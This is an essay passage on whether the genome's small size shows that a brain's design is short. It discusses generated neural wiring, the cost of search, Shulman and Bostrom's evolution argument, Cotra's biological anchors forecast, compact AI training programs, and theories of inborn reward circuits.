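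A small g-network solved the problem. It takes the sending neuron, the receiving neuron and the module number, and returns the weight of the connection between the two neurons. Training the connections between modules directly means learning a number of values that grows in proportion to the number of modules and to the square of their size. With the g-network, that number stays nearly constant as modules are added. The connections it generates are similar from one module to the next, with correlations of 0.67 to 0.90, compared with 0.05 to 0.14 after direct training. The modules therefore needed different connections, but the differences could follow a simple pattern.

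Hamidi and colleagues then added random errors to the connections of networks that could remember 40 digits. The generated networks withstood the errors better when modules had fewer than 60 neurons. Depending on their random starting weights, some g-networks took a long time to start learning. The method also relies on the same kind of gradient training that Shuvaev and colleagues used. Connections between real brain regions may be far less regular than those between modules that all do versions of one task.

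An animal's brain has to work while it is still growing, and a code that produces only the finished network does not cover the earlier stages. In *Learning Time-Varying Connectomes for Stable Behavior Across Development*, Fehrman, Morra and Naumann (November 2026) looked for a single code that works at every age. Their generator takes the positions of two neurons and the animal's age, and returns whether the neurons are connected and with what weight. They found the code by simulated evolution, with 100 candidates mutating and competing over 200 generations, so no learned weights entered it.

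The generated networks steered a simulated animal in two tasks: turning to follow a moving background, which is a zebrafish reflex, and swimming towards a light. In one growth plan, a network loosely modelled on a fish grew from 80 to 164 neurons, not counting sensory and motor neurons. In the other, a ring-shaped network grew from 20 to 296. As each network grew, its neurons also moved and responded faster.

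Codes that evolved only on the youngest network generally failed at later ages, and codes that evolved only on the adult network failed at earlier ages. Codes tested at only three ages during evolution often produced the behaviour at the ages in between too, more reliably for the moving background than for the light. The wiring changed considerably as the network aged, in ways that differed between codes. Some codes came to depend on neurons that appeared late, while others worked almost as well without them.

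Fehrman's generator can calculate the wiring for any age directly, so for these two reflexes there is a shortcut of the kind Hiesinger doubted. But a genome also has to provide for what the researchers supplied themselves. They decided when each neuron appears, where it moves and which regions may connect, and they gave the program the direction of the background's motion instead of having it work that out from an image.

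## Whether a short design is easy to find, and genome size in AI forecasts

Shuvaev and Barabási's groups generated networks from short codes, but they could not write the codes down directly and needed long training runs to find them. Kurzweil ends his argument by observing that people already write programs as large as the brain's design. Programmers usually know what each part of their program is for, but nobody knows this about the brain's design. Someone has to discover the design, and its length is a poor guide to how long that will take.

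### Length and the cost of search

Kurzweil's 25 megabytes are 200 million bits, so there are 2^200,000,000 different programs of that size, a number with about 60 million digits. A computer that had tested 10^18 programs every second since the Big Bang, starting with the shortest, would have finished only the programs up to 14 bytes long.

How much a search can improve on blind testing depends on what each failed try reveals. A lock with five dials of ten digits has 100,000 combinations, and a thief may have to try every one if the lock opens only when all five digits are right. But 50 tries are enough to find a combination of the same length if each dial clicks at its correct digit.

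A short program can also be very hard to understand. In 1962 the mathematician Tibor Radó proposed a contest among Turing machines, simple imaginary computers that read and write symbols on an endless tape. A machine with five internal states and two symbols follows a table of ten instructions, which fits in less than six bytes. There are about 17 trillion such tables. The winner is the machine that runs longest on a blank tape before stopping.

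In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state machine that stops after 47,176,870 steps. Proving that no other five-state machine stops later took until 2024, because someone had to show that each remaining machine either stops sooner or never stops. About a dozen behaved so intricately that they needed individual proofs. Most software is much easier to follow than these machines, because programmers build it from parts they can test separately. Nobody knows how closely the brain's design resembles either kind of program.

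One reply is that engineers don't need the brain's exact design, since many others may work equally well. But even if many designs work, a blind search could take too long to find one. Suppose that all but 100 of the 200 million bits could take any value. One program in 2^100 would then work, and a computer testing 10^18 programs a second would need about 40,000 years to find one.

A better reply is that engineers don't search blindly, because they can test parts separately, work out why a design failed, and change it accordingly, as Turing expected the builders of a child machine to do. They can also study working brains, which was Kurzweil's plan. The effort required then depends on how easily neuroscientists can extract the principles, and Allen and Greaves expected their complexity brake to make this slow.

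Evolution had no foresight, but it can't have relied on blind testing either. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) cites a very rough estimate by Eric Baum that between 10^30 and 10^40 creatures have lived on Earth. Even if 10^40 creatures each had a different genome, they could have tried every possible sequence only up to a length of 66 base pairs. The functional part of the human genome has more than 200 million. Evolution must have built it up through intermediate stages that were useful in themselves.

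### What evolution's success shows

Some writers, including the roboticist Hans Moravec and the philosopher David Chalmers, argue that if a blind process produced human intelligence, engineers can probably do the same before long. Shulman and Bostrom point out that this argument requires that evolution could produce intelligence reasonably easily. In one scenario they consider, small improvements lead smoothly from the simplest nervous systems to human-level brains, and most planets with life eventually produce such brains. In the other, workable designs are rare and no smooth path leads to them, so only one in 10^1000 planets with life produces human-level brains.

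Anyone who asks whether a short design is easy to find must live on a planet where evolution produced intelligence. Humans would therefore find intelligent ancestors whether the search was easy or hard. Philosophers call this an observation selection effect. The human genome would also be the same length in either case, so we can't settle the question from its size.

Philosophers disagree about how to reason in this situation. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the dispute with a fair coin toss. If the coin lands heads, ten people wake up in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, a thousand people wake up in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. You know all this, and then learn that your room is one of the first ten.

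Under the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), you reason as if you were a random member of some group of observers, such as everyone in the rooms. After heads, all of them have a low room number, and after tails only 1 percent do, so learning that your number is low raises the probability of heads from 1/2 to 100/101. Under the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA), your existence is also evidence for hypotheses with more observers, so before you learn your room number, tails is a hundred times as likely as heads. Learning that the number is low cancels this advantage and makes the two equally likely.

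SIA strongly favours the hypothesis that intelligence evolves easily, because 10^1000 times as many planets would then have observers like us. That would outweigh almost any evidence from biology. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that some people will object to drawing such a strong conclusion from so little observation. SIA also implies that anyone who thinks there is even the slightest chance that the universe contains infinitely many observers like themselves should be certain that it does.

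On SSA, with intelligent beings as the group, our own existence favours neither possibility, so we need other evidence. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny worm-like creature that lived at least 560 million years ago. Yet octopuses evolved large nervous systems, memory and tool use, and crows and elephants also became intelligent separately from us. Our existence did not depend on this, so it is good evidence that evolution can produce fairly clever animals from ones with primitive nervous systems without extraordinary luck. However, octopus brains may work in a way that could never lead to human abilities, and all these animals inherited neurons from the same ancestor. The origin of neurons, or the last step to human intelligence, could still have been a fluke.

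The timing of evolution is further evidence about how hard intelligence was to find. Suppose that intelligence requires *n* steps in order, each so unlikely that it would normally take longer than a planet stays habitable. Among the few planets that complete all the steps, the fraction that do so within the first fraction *f* of their habitable period is about *f*^*n*. Humans appeared about four-fifths of the way through Earth's habitable period. If there were seven such steps, 0.8^7, or about 21 percent, of successful planets would finish at least this early. If there were a hundred, only about one in five billion would.

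The evidence is therefore compatible with a few very lucky steps but not with hundreds. Shulman and Bostrom infer that at most one such step probably occurred in the six million years since the human and chimpanzee lineages split. They conclude that the self-sampling assumption (SSA) gives the argument from evolution perhaps moderate support. But even if evolution found intelligence easily, anyone who predicts that engineers will find it soon still has to show that engineers are good at this kind of search.

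Engineers could in principle rerun evolution on a computer. Shulman and Bostrom estimated that the world's insects have about 10^24 neurons at any time, and allowed 10^25 for all animals. They put the computing power needed to simulate that many neurons over a billion years of evolution, within one year, at between 10^31 and 10^44 operations per second, although their figures for a single neuron put the lower end at about 10^34. The fastest supercomputer of the time reached 10^16, and they calculated that a century of progress at the usual rate would not close the gap.

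An artificial version of evolution could require less computation, because much of natural selection does not contribute to intelligence. Mutations that have always been lethal keep recurring, and much of the selection comes from contests between immune systems and parasites. Engineers could select for intelligence alone, using tests that gradually become harder. Shulman and Bostrom thought the reduction might be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude and saw no way to narrow this down.

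### Genome size in Cotra's forecast

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, tried to put numbers on the cost of finding a design. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, estimated how much computation it would take to train transformative AI with the methods of 2020. Transformative AI means AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Most of the estimates use the formula

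training operations = F × H × K·P^α.

F is the number of operations the model performs per second when it runs at human speed. P is the number of weights, and K·P^α is the number of examples the model needs to learn from. Cotra put α at about 0.8, so ten times as many weights require about six times as many examples. H is the horizon length in seconds, which the research group Epoch AI explains as the amount of data needed to tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse. The horizon is about a second for predicting the next word, but could be years for a skill such as running a company.

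Cotra estimated that an ordinary neural network doing about ten times as much computation as a human brain would have 3 × 10^14 weights. Her genome anchor replaces this with 7.5 × 10^8, one weight for each byte of the genome. The idea is that evolution searched among small genomes that produce large brains, not among all possible large brains, and that engineers might do the same. F stays at about 10^16. H averages about five years under this anchor, because Cotra assumes that the model has to acquire an ability, such as learning quickly, that evolution could select for only over a whole generation. The median result is 3 × 10^33 operations, which implies roughly two billion examples, each five years long.

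The evolution anchor uses no weights or examples, only the computation in all the nervous systems that took part in the search:

- Time since the first neurons: about 10^16 seconds.
- Animals alive at any time: about 10^21, mostly tiny worms.
- Operations per second in each: about 10^4.
- Total: 10^16 × 10^21 × 10^4 = 10^41 operations.

Cotra's figure covers a single planet. If intelligence usually fails to evolve, a simulation would have to repeat the search many times, which would take far more computation.

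She gave each hypothesis a probability of being roughly right:

| Hypothesis | What determines the cost | Median operations | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Computation in one brain up to age 32, adjusted upwards | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-sized network, H up to 17 minutes | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | One weight per byte of genome, H of 1 to 32 years | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-sized network, H from 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
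| Long horizon | Brain-sized network, H from 9 hours to 32 years | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | Computation in all nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these | More than the evolution anchor | – | 10% |

Cotra used the raw size of the genome and noted that a more careful estimate would ask what fraction matters for the brain. Counting only the functional part, about a tenth of the genome, would reduce the estimated computation about sixfold, to 5 × 10^32. Using Kurzweil's figure of 25 million bytes would reduce it to about 2 × 10^32. Both changes are small in a table that covers thirteen orders of magnitude.

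She had more serious doubts about whether engineers could do such a search. Typical networks perform 1 to 100 operations per weight at each step, while a network with a genome's worth of weights would have to perform millions per weight. Building one would require either an understanding of how genes build brains or an equally good substitute. There was also little evidence that the usual training methods could find good settings for so few weights. Shuvaev and colleagues have since trained such compact codes, but for much easier tasks, such as recognising digits.

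Cotra found another interpretation of the anchor more plausible, in which the network has the usual enormous number of weights but needs only as many of the long, compute-intensive training examples as a genome-sized network would. She tested this on mice, whose genomes are about as large as ours. On the same assumptions, a model that learns new video games as well as a person does should have cost only about $2 million to train in 2020. Various attempts had failed to achieve this, which she considered substantial evidence against the anchor.

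### Critics and later results

Cotra combined these estimates with forecasts of spending, chip prices and better algorithms. According to Scott Alexander's *Biological Anchors* (2022), this gave a 10 percent chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50 percent by 2052 and almost 80 percent by 2100.

Yudkowsky attacked the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), an essay written mostly as an imaginary dialogue. He noted that a brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody expects human-level AI to arrive when computers can draw 20 watts, because brains and computers use energy too differently. He argued that they use computation just as differently. He also recalled someone estimating around 2006 that evolution had used about 10^43 operations, and concluding that AI was far away. Yudkowsky thought this estimate was bound to be too high, because people would re-evolve a mind only if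 they had no idea how to design one, and as they learn more, they find methods that need less computation.

This is a good reason not to treat evolution's computation as a best guess. Cotra mostly used it as a ceiling, since she thought it 90 percent likely that 10^41 operations or fewer would be enough. Yudkowsky's objection is stronger against the genome anchor, which treats a byte of DNA and a weight as equivalent even though they have quite different functions. The genome argument doesn't depend on that equivalence, because it limits only the length of the design and doesn't estimate the computation needed to find it.

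In 2022 Cotra moved her median date for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2040 and raised its probability by 2036 from 15 to 35 percent. She now thought that automating AI research might be enough to transform the world, and that an AI system could do this without first learning to acquire new skills as efficiently as people do. The genome anchor had assumed training on examples that last for years, and her new view removed much of the reason for that assumption. The same year, Marius Hobbhahn reran her forecasting model with different assumptions in *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* and found 2025 to 2040 the most likely period.

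The largest error in Cotra's 2020 forecast was in its estimate of computing growth, not in its biology. Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) draws on John Crox's comparison of the forecast with data up to 2025. Cotra had expected effective computation, which counts both extra operations and more efficient use of them, to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold, mainly because algorithms improved much faster than she had assumed from a single study of image recognition. When Crox put the measured rates into a 2023 update of the model, its date for human-level AI moved from 2043 to 2030.

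The largest model of 2020 took about 10^23 operations to train. From that starting point, effective computation would reach the genome anchor's 3 × 10^33 operations in about 2039 if it grew 3.6-fold a year, and in about 2030 if it grew 10.7-fold a year. Over six years, the faster rate gives nearly 700 times as much effective computation as the slower one, whereas replacing the raw genome with its functional part changes the anchor only sixfold.

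If the faster rate continued through 2026, the largest training runs are now equivalent to a little over 10^29 operations with 2020 methods. That is between Cotra's lifetime and short-horizon figures, and about four orders of magnitude below the genome anchor. Yet the strongest models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and developers did not have to train them on billions of five-year examples. Cotra had suggested that skills learned on short tasks might carry over to longer ones.

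World economic growth is still far below the 30 percent a year that Cotra associated with transformative AI, so we don't yet know how much computation such AI requires. But the models that have come closest have far more weights than the genome has bytes. The short part of their design is the code that trains them.

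## Short learning programs trained on large data, 2012 to 2026

In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Its three designers wrote a program that set about 60 million weights at random, then trained it on 1.2 million labelled photographs, adjusting the weights after each batch to reduce errors. They wrote no rules for telling a cat from a ship. Over the next fourteen years, developers used much larger versions of the same approach for speech, games and text.

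Training a large network with a short program resembles Kurzweil's account of the brain, in which a short inborn design and a great deal of experience produce a large, detailed system. Turing hoped for roughly the same from his child machine. If the resemblance is close, trained networks are direct evidence that a compact design can be enough. But a genome and a training program may have different functions, and researchers who have compared them disagree about which part of a trained network corresponds to what an animal inherits.

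### The bitter lesson

*The Bitter Lesson* (2019), by the computer scientist Richard Sutton, describes a pattern behind such successes. Researchers repeatedly built their own knowledge of a subject into their programs, which helped at first. Progress then stalled, and more general methods that could use more computation overtook these programs. The chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 searched enormous numbers of positions, while most chess researchers had tried to program an understanding of the game. Twenty years later, Go programs succeeded by combining search with learning from games against themselves. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract.

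Sutton concluded that "the actual contents of minds are tremendously, irredeemably complex", and that programmers should build in only the methods for discovering those contents. Kurzweil also thought that most of an adult mind's contents come from outside its design, but he wanted to copy the brain's methods region by region. Sutton's history gives some reason to avoid that approach. But it is mainly about researchers' beliefs about their own thinking, so it doesn't show that accurate knowledge of brain circuits would be useless.

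Better methods have mattered as well as more computation. In the October 2025 interview *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, the AI researcher told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel about rebuilding a 1989 network that recognised handwritten digits. He halved its error rate by adding algorithms from the following 33 years. To improve it further, he needed ten times as much training data and much longer training.

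### Code, weights and data

Karpathy has also published some of the shortest complete programs for training a language model. *microgpt.py* (2026) is a single file of about 200 lines, or roughly 10 kilobytes. It learns to invent people's names from a list of real ones:

1. Give every letter a number, and fill the network's 4,192 weights with random values.
2. Take a name from the list. At each position, use the network to calculate a probability for every possible next letter.
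3. Measure the error as −log(p), where p is the probability the network gave to the letter that actually came next, and average this over the name.
4. Calculate how a small change in each weight would affect the error, and move each weight slightly in the direction that reduces it.
5. Repeat with other names, for 1,000 steps in all.

The error in step 3 is how DNA compression programs measure the space needed to store a base pair, so a network that predicts well could also compress well.

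According to a comment at the top of *microgpt*, the file is the complete algorithm and everything else is "just efficiency". The network has one layer and a width of 16. Changing those two numbers to the 80 layers and width of 8,192 used in Meta's language model Llama 3 70B would give it 64 billion weights, close to Llama's 70 billion. Llama has some refinements that *microgpt* lacks, but adding them would not take much code.

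The enlarged version would be far too slow to train, though. Training Llama 3 70B took about 6 × 10^24 operations, using the standard estimate of six operations per weight for each token of training text. Karpathy's program handles numbers one at a time in plain Python, at perhaps a million operations a second, so the same training would take it about 200 billion years.

Karpathy's nanochat is a more practical program that covers every stage of building a small chatbot. Willison (2025), in *nanochat*, reports that it has about 8,000 lines, and that training a model that can hold a conversation takes four hours on eight rented graphics chips, for about $100. *Build a ChatGPT Clone for $100* gives the code's size as 334 kilobytes. Meta's training code is not public, so this report uses nanochat in its place.

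The other two sizes are those of Llama's weights and its training text. Meta lists 70 billion weights and more than 15 trillion tokens of training text, where a token is a word or part of a word. At two bytes per weight, the figure Willison gives for an earlier model of the same size, the weights take up 140 gigabytes. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical report, gives an average of 3.94 characters per token for English. At one byte per character, the text takes up about 59 terabytes.

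| | Language model | Human brain |
|---|---|---|
| Starting specification | 334 kilobytes of code (nanochat) | at most about 60–85 megabytes of functional DNA |
| Detailed result | 140 gigabytes of weights (Llama 3 70B) | 460 terabytes of connections (Zador's list) |
| Experience | 59 terabytes of text | up to 16 terabytes a year from one eye |

The weights are about 420,000 times as large as the code, and the list of brain connections is five to eight million times as large as the functional genome. Neither result is a description length. Chance produced many of the brain's connections, and the chance events in a growing brain leave no record from which they could be repeated. Chance also affects a network's weights, but in Karpathy's short program it is artificial. One line sets a starting number, 42, from which Python calculates every "random" value, so a second run on the same machine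 should produce the same weights.

Besides writing the code for Llama 3, Meta's engineers used filters to remove duplicate and low-quality pages from its training data, and decided how much text of each kind to include. For the flagship model, about half the tokens were general knowledge, a quarter mathematics and reasoning, 17 percent computer code and 8 percent text in languages other than English. Some of the filters were trained on labels produced by the previous model, Llama 2. A full specification of the training would therefore include either those filters or the means to recreate them.

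Although the code was short, Meta also used over ten million examples annotated by people, after the main training, to turn the model into a helpful assistant. At a kilobyte each, these examples would take up 10 gigabytes, more than a hundred times the size of the functional genome.

### The libraries and chips

A training program needs other software and hardware to run, as a genome needs a cell. Nanochat uses PyTorch, a software library for neural networks. A normal installation of PyTorch, with its supporting libraries for graphics chips, takes up several gigabytes. Each of the chips used has 80 billion transistors. For its largest model, Meta also wrote its own version of a library for communication between chips and divided the network across up to 16,000 chips.

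By the rough count given earlier, the egg adds only a few megabytes to the genome, because the genome contains the instructions for making most of the cell's machinery, whereas Nanochat contains no instructions for making a graphics chip. A fair comparison must either add the libraries and chip designs to the code or remove from the genome whatever only builds and maintains cells. The neuroscientist Adam Marblestone told Patel in *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain* that much of the genome goes towards having a working cell, and that people share a lot of it with yeast.

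Karpathy's short program carries out every step of the learning using only Python and four of its standard modules, with no neural-network library. The gigabytes in PyTorch therefore provide speed and convenience, not a long and essential part of the method. Software that decodes DNA involves the same trade-off between length and speed, but engineers have already written the long, fast version for neural networks.

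### Whether training resembles a lifetime or evolution

Patel and Karpathy disagreed at first about what the genome provides. Karpathy's example was a zebra, which runs after its mother within minutes of birth. He said that evolution must have some way of encoding the weights of a neural network in DNA. Patel replied that a model's weights are like a finished brain, which does not exist in a sperm or an egg, and that the genome has no room for every synapse. He thought evolution had come closer to finding the algorithm that does the learning during a lifetime. (He gave the genome's size as three gigabytes, which counts a whole byte for each base pair.)

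Karpathy mostly accepted this. He agreed that the genome contains learning algorithms and called the compression involved "miraculous". The zebra example still counts against the view that the genome contains only a learning algorithm. Zador had made the same point using newborn colts, and his laboratory's experiments show that a short code can produce a network that starts with some abilities.

Karpathy and Patel also discussed pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text. Karpathy called it "crappy evolution", a practical way to give a model a lot of built-in knowledge to start from. Patel objected that evolution gives animals a way to find knowledge, while pretraining gives a model the knowledge itself. Karpathy answered that pretraining does both. A model trained on enough text can also learn a new pattern from the text it is given, without any change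 to its weights. This ability, called in-context learning, develops during training without anyone writing an algorithm for it.

In-context learning retains far more detail per token than pretraining does. Patel calculated that the weights of Llama 3 70B can store only 0.07 bits per training token, while the model's working memory grows by 320 kilobytes for each token in a conversation, a 35-million-fold difference. Karpathy compared the knowledge in the weights to a hazy memory of something read a year ago.

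These two kinds of learning give two ways to match a model with an animal:

| In the animal | If pretraining is like a lifetime | If pretraining is like evolution |
|---|---|---|
| Inherited design | Training code, 334 kilobytes | Trained weights, 140 gigabytes |
| Learning during life | Pretraining on 59 terabytes of text | In-context learning |

The model's inherited design is about 200 times shorter than the functional genome if pretraining is like a lifetime, but about 2,000 times longer if pretraining is like evolution. Pretraining resembles a lifetime in that programmers write the code before the network has seen any data, but it resembles evolution in that Meta trained the model once and every copy now starts from the same weights.

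Kurzweil wanted to know how much people would have to write, and on either comparison that is the training code. But an animal inherits a capable learner encoded in at most 85 megabytes, and nobody has shown that the learner inside a language model would fit into so little space. Karpathy hopes researchers will find a way to remove most of a model's knowledge and keep what he calls the "cognitive core", the part that reasons and solves problems. He suspects that models would do better with less knowledge, because they rely on it too much when a problem is unlike anything on the internet.

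### One learning method for the cortex

The human brain would be more like a trained network if its whole cortex used a single learning method than if each area had its own. The American neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle proposed in 1978 that all parts of the neocortex perform the same basic operation. He noted that they have a similar layered structure, and argued that one area handles vision and another touch mainly because of what each is connected to.

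In the best-known test, beginning in the 1980s, Mriganka Sur and colleagues operated on newborn ferrets to destroy the normal route from the ears to the thalamus, which relays sensory signals to the cortex. Nerve fibres from the eyes grew into the part of the thalamus that had lost its input, and that part then sent visual signals to the auditory cortex. Many cells there came to respond to lines at particular angles, as cells in the visual cortex do.

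In 2000 Sur's group tested whether the animals could see with this tissue. The ferrets, rewired on only one side of the brain, learned to go to one spout for a sound and another for a light. When the researchers then showed them a light that only the rewired side could detect, the ferrets went to the spout for light.

The auditory cortex can evidently learn to process images. But the ferrets' vision was less sharp through the auditory cortex than through the normal visual route, and the cells' preferred angles formed a less orderly map. Some differences between the two areas may therefore be inborn. Both are sensory areas, so the experiment does not show that either could learn to plan or speak.

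In people who are blind from birth, too, cortex takes on a different job when its usual input is missing. The parts that would normally process images respond to touch during Braille reading and to spoken language.

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes defends a version of Mountcastle's view in *"Learning from scratch" in the brain*, which he revised in January 2026. He acknowledges that parts of the cortex differ in their cells, their connections and their number of layers, which ranges from three to six and is sometimes higher. But three-layered and six-layered cortex blend into each other gradually. Byrnes argues that two unrelated algorithms could not blend this way, since nobody can turn a sorting program into a different kind of program in small steps and keep it useful at every step. He compares the differences to changes in the settings of one learning algorithm.

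Others, including Zador, give inborn specialisation more weight. He told Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory that people learn language easily because they have neural circuits "primed and ready" for it. A 2023 study of eight areas of the human cortex found the same broad classes of cell in every area, but the proportions differed and some types were found only in the primary visual cortex. These results fit either one algorithm with different settings or a set of related algorithms. It is hard to think of an experiment on adult tissue that would distinguish these possibilities.

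Byrnes says that his view that the cortex is useless until it learns would hold even if 50,000 parts of the cortex each ran a completely different learning algorithm. At a kilobyte each, those algorithms would take up 50 megabytes, most of the functional genome. A few hundred areas with a few kilobytes of settings each would need only about a megabyte. The genome's size therefore rules out extreme variety but leaves plenty of room for real differences between areas.

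### A learner and a set of reward functions

Byrnes divides the brain into two systems. The learning subsystem, mainly the cortex, striatum and cerebellum, makes up more than 90 percent of the brain's volume. He hypothesizes that its output is at first no more useful to the animal than random output, and improves only with experience. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, works from birth. It produces reflexes and the signals that train the rest of the brain.

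Byrnes's learning subsystem has inborn learning rules, large-scale wiring and settings, so it isn't a blank slate. It also doesn't have to learn from the outside world. Byrnes imagines a bird that is born able to judge a good song but not to sing one. The bird could learn by trial and error until it judges its own song to be good, and biologists would rightly call the result innate.

Byrnes thinks the cortex can't do anything useful at birth, so he has to attribute a newborn's abilities to the brainstem. He cites a 2023 review by Mark Blumberg and Karen Adolph, who concluded that the cortex does not control a baby's eyes, face, head or limbs at birth and takes over gradually during the first year and beyond. He warns that the evidence from infants is hard to interpret, because by three months a baby has been awake for about four million seconds and could have learned a good deal. Researchers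 have also argued for decades about whether newborns imitate an adult who sticks out a tongue, since babies also stick out their tongues in response to flashing lights and bursts of music.

This answers part of Zador's case. A zebra could run soon after birth because of circuits in its brainstem and spinal cord, even if its cortex still had nearly everything to learn. The genome would then have to encode both a compact learner and a collection of specific reactions.

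Marblestone adopted this view. In *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, published in Asterisk, he argues that AI researchers have largely mastered network designs and learning rules but have neglected the training signals that determine what a network learns. Most language models are first trained to do one simple thing, predict the next token. Marblestone thinks evolution gave the brain many training signals, for different areas and different stages of life. For example, young squirrels might find acorns rewarding, and beavers might find picking up sticks rewarding.

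Such signals have to work with ideas that did not exist when the genome evolved. A person can feel ashamed of a mistake made in front of an important scientist, but no gene can contain the concept of a scientist. Byrnes's proposed solution uses groups of neurons that he calls Thought Assessors. Marblestone explained it to Patel with the example of a spider:

1. An inborn circuit with its own simple visual system detects something small and dark skittering towards the body, and triggers a flinch.
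2. A Thought Assessor learns to predict the flinch from whatever was active in the cortex just before.
3. Inputs that improve the prediction stay connected, and the others weaken.
4. The cortex meanwhile learns what spiders are and what people call them. When someone says there is a spider on your back, the neurons for "spider" activate the same predictor, and you feel alarmed.

The inborn part only needs to describe a small, dark, moving thing. Learning extends it to the word "spider", pictures of spiders and rooms where spiders live.

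Songbirds have a reward signal that depends on something learned. A young bird memorises an older bird's song and then practises thousands of times. Some of its dopamine neurons, which signal how well things are going, fire according to how close a note comes to the memorised version. They stop responding this way when the bird sings to a potential mate. The bird's genes cannot specify the tutor's song, but they evidently provide a way to compare whatever song it memorises with its own singing.

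Patel told Marblestone that this helped to explain how such a small genome could build an intelligent brain. A reward function is "literally a line" of Python, he said, so a thousand of them would not take up much space. At Kurzweil's 25 bytes per line, a thousand lines would be 25 kilobytes. In a comment on *The heritability of human values*, Byrnes guessed that the inborn reward circuits would need thousands of lines of pseudocode, an informal outline of a program, while everything an adult likes and wants would need millions or billions.

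These are guesses, because nobody has written the lines. A line such as "if something skitters towards the skin, flinch" also relies on a visual system that can recognise skittering. Patel noticed this difficulty, and Marblestone agreed that the wiring is complicated, so he expects much of the brain's share of the genome to specify it. The true length could be hundreds of times Patel's estimate and still fit into the functional part of the genome.

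### The evidence from cell types

Marblestone's main physical evidence comes from atlases that sort brain cells by the genes they use. He reasons that an inborn circuit needs more kinds of cell than a learning circuit, because each growing neuron has to recognise its partner by the molecules that partner carries. In a learning circuit, experience determines which connections become strong. A 2023 atlas of the mouse brain by Fei Chen and colleagues found a disproportionate number of cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, where Byrnes puts most of the steering subsystem.

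Other atlases support the count. The Allen Institute's mouse atlas, also from 2023, groups about four million cells into 5,322 clusters and has more neuron types in the lower part of the brain than in the upper part, which includes the cortex. An atlas of more than three million cells from human brains shows especially great diversity in the midbrain and hindbrain.

However, the Allen researchers also reported that the many cell types in the lower part of the brain are closely related, while the upper part has fewer types that differ more from one another. The number of types depends on how small a difference researchers count, and a hundred slight variants might take less DNA to specify than ten very different cells. The atlases therefore don't show how much of the genome goes to learning and how much to steering. The total wouldn't be a problem either, since a separate kilobyte of regulatory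 DNA for each of the 5,322 clusters would come to only about 5 megabytes.

The atlases also don't show what most of these cells do. The hypothalamus regulates hormones, thirst and body temperature, and the brainstem controls breathing. Those tasks might require many cell types even if none of those cells trained the cortex. Marblestone told Patel that researchers do not know how the cells are connected or what their circuits mean.

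Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard identified neurons in the mouse hypothalamus that make isolation unpleasant and company more rewarding, according to Asterisk. In fruit flies, about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron send signals to separate compartments of a brain structure used for learning. This is good evidence that even a small brain has several training signals. Byrnes predicts that people have hundreds or thousands, but nobody has confirmed this yet.

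### What the genome cannot reach

In *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022), the AI researcher Alex Turner tried to work out which inborn reactions are possible. He compared the genome to programmers who want a neural network to value trees. Before training, they can't write code that counts the trees the network is thinking about, because they don't know which of its neurons will come to represent a tree. Turner argued that the genome likewise can't contain a circuit that detects the thought of death and responds with fear, because the idea of death will not form at a predictable place in the brain.

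Turner drew the same conclusion about thoughts of family, of cheating on a partner, and of another person's status. An inborn detector for cute faces is possible because the genome can connect a circuit to the eyes, whose cells have predictable positions. But he thought most human values must arise indirectly, from fairly simple inborn rewards and a lifetime of learning.

The genome might be able to locate the idea of a person if everyone's brain put it in roughly the same place. Turner answered that the cortex of someone born blind develops very different functional areas, so a circuit that checked the usual place would fail. Yet blind people care about others as much as anyone does. After several revisions, he estimated a 3 percent chance that the genome has direct access to several such mental events.

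A longer genome would not remove Turner's obstacle, because it still could not list the address of a neuron whose role depends on future experience. His argument supports a short design in a different way from Kurzweil's, by suggesting that detailed instructions about learned ideas would be of little use in the genome.

Commenters on the essay suggested how evolution might have overcome the obstacle. One pointed to imprinting, in which a newly hatched chick learns to follow its mother. A crude inborn detector responds to her at the right time, which identifies the neurons that are learning to represent her, and these neurons gradually take over from the detector. As one would expect from this mechanism, a chick that sees the wrong object first may follow that instead. Another commenter argued that animals had systems for hunger and other bodily needs long before they had complex brains, and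 that evolution only had to connect the newer learning circuits to signals from those systems.

Both suggestions, like Byrnes's Thought Assessors, use a simple signal with a fixed location to find a complicated idea whose location is not fixed. They are compatible with Turner's claim that the genome cannot find the idea directly, but they weaken his conclusion about how specific inborn values can be. *The heritability of human values* criticises his view with evidence from behaviour genetics. However, heritability measures how far genetic differences account for differences between people. Friendliness could be heritable because genes make company slightly more rewarding for some people than for others, without a circuit that detects the thought of a friend.

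### Words, text and search

Language models have so far needed many more words than people do. Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which is about 11 trillion words at three-quarters of a word per token. Someone who hears or reads 30,000 words a day takes in about 220 million in twenty years, or one fifty-thousandth as many.

People also receive a great deal of information besides language. In twenty years, one eye could send the brain up to 320 terabytes, more than five times the size of Llama's text. But people who are blind from birth learn to speak and reason without it. The brain therefore seems to learn more from each word, perhaps because of its reward functions, a better learning algorithm, or both. A machine that learned from as little language as a child does might need a longer design than nanochat, and the success of short programs trained on enormous data sets doesn't show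 how much longer.

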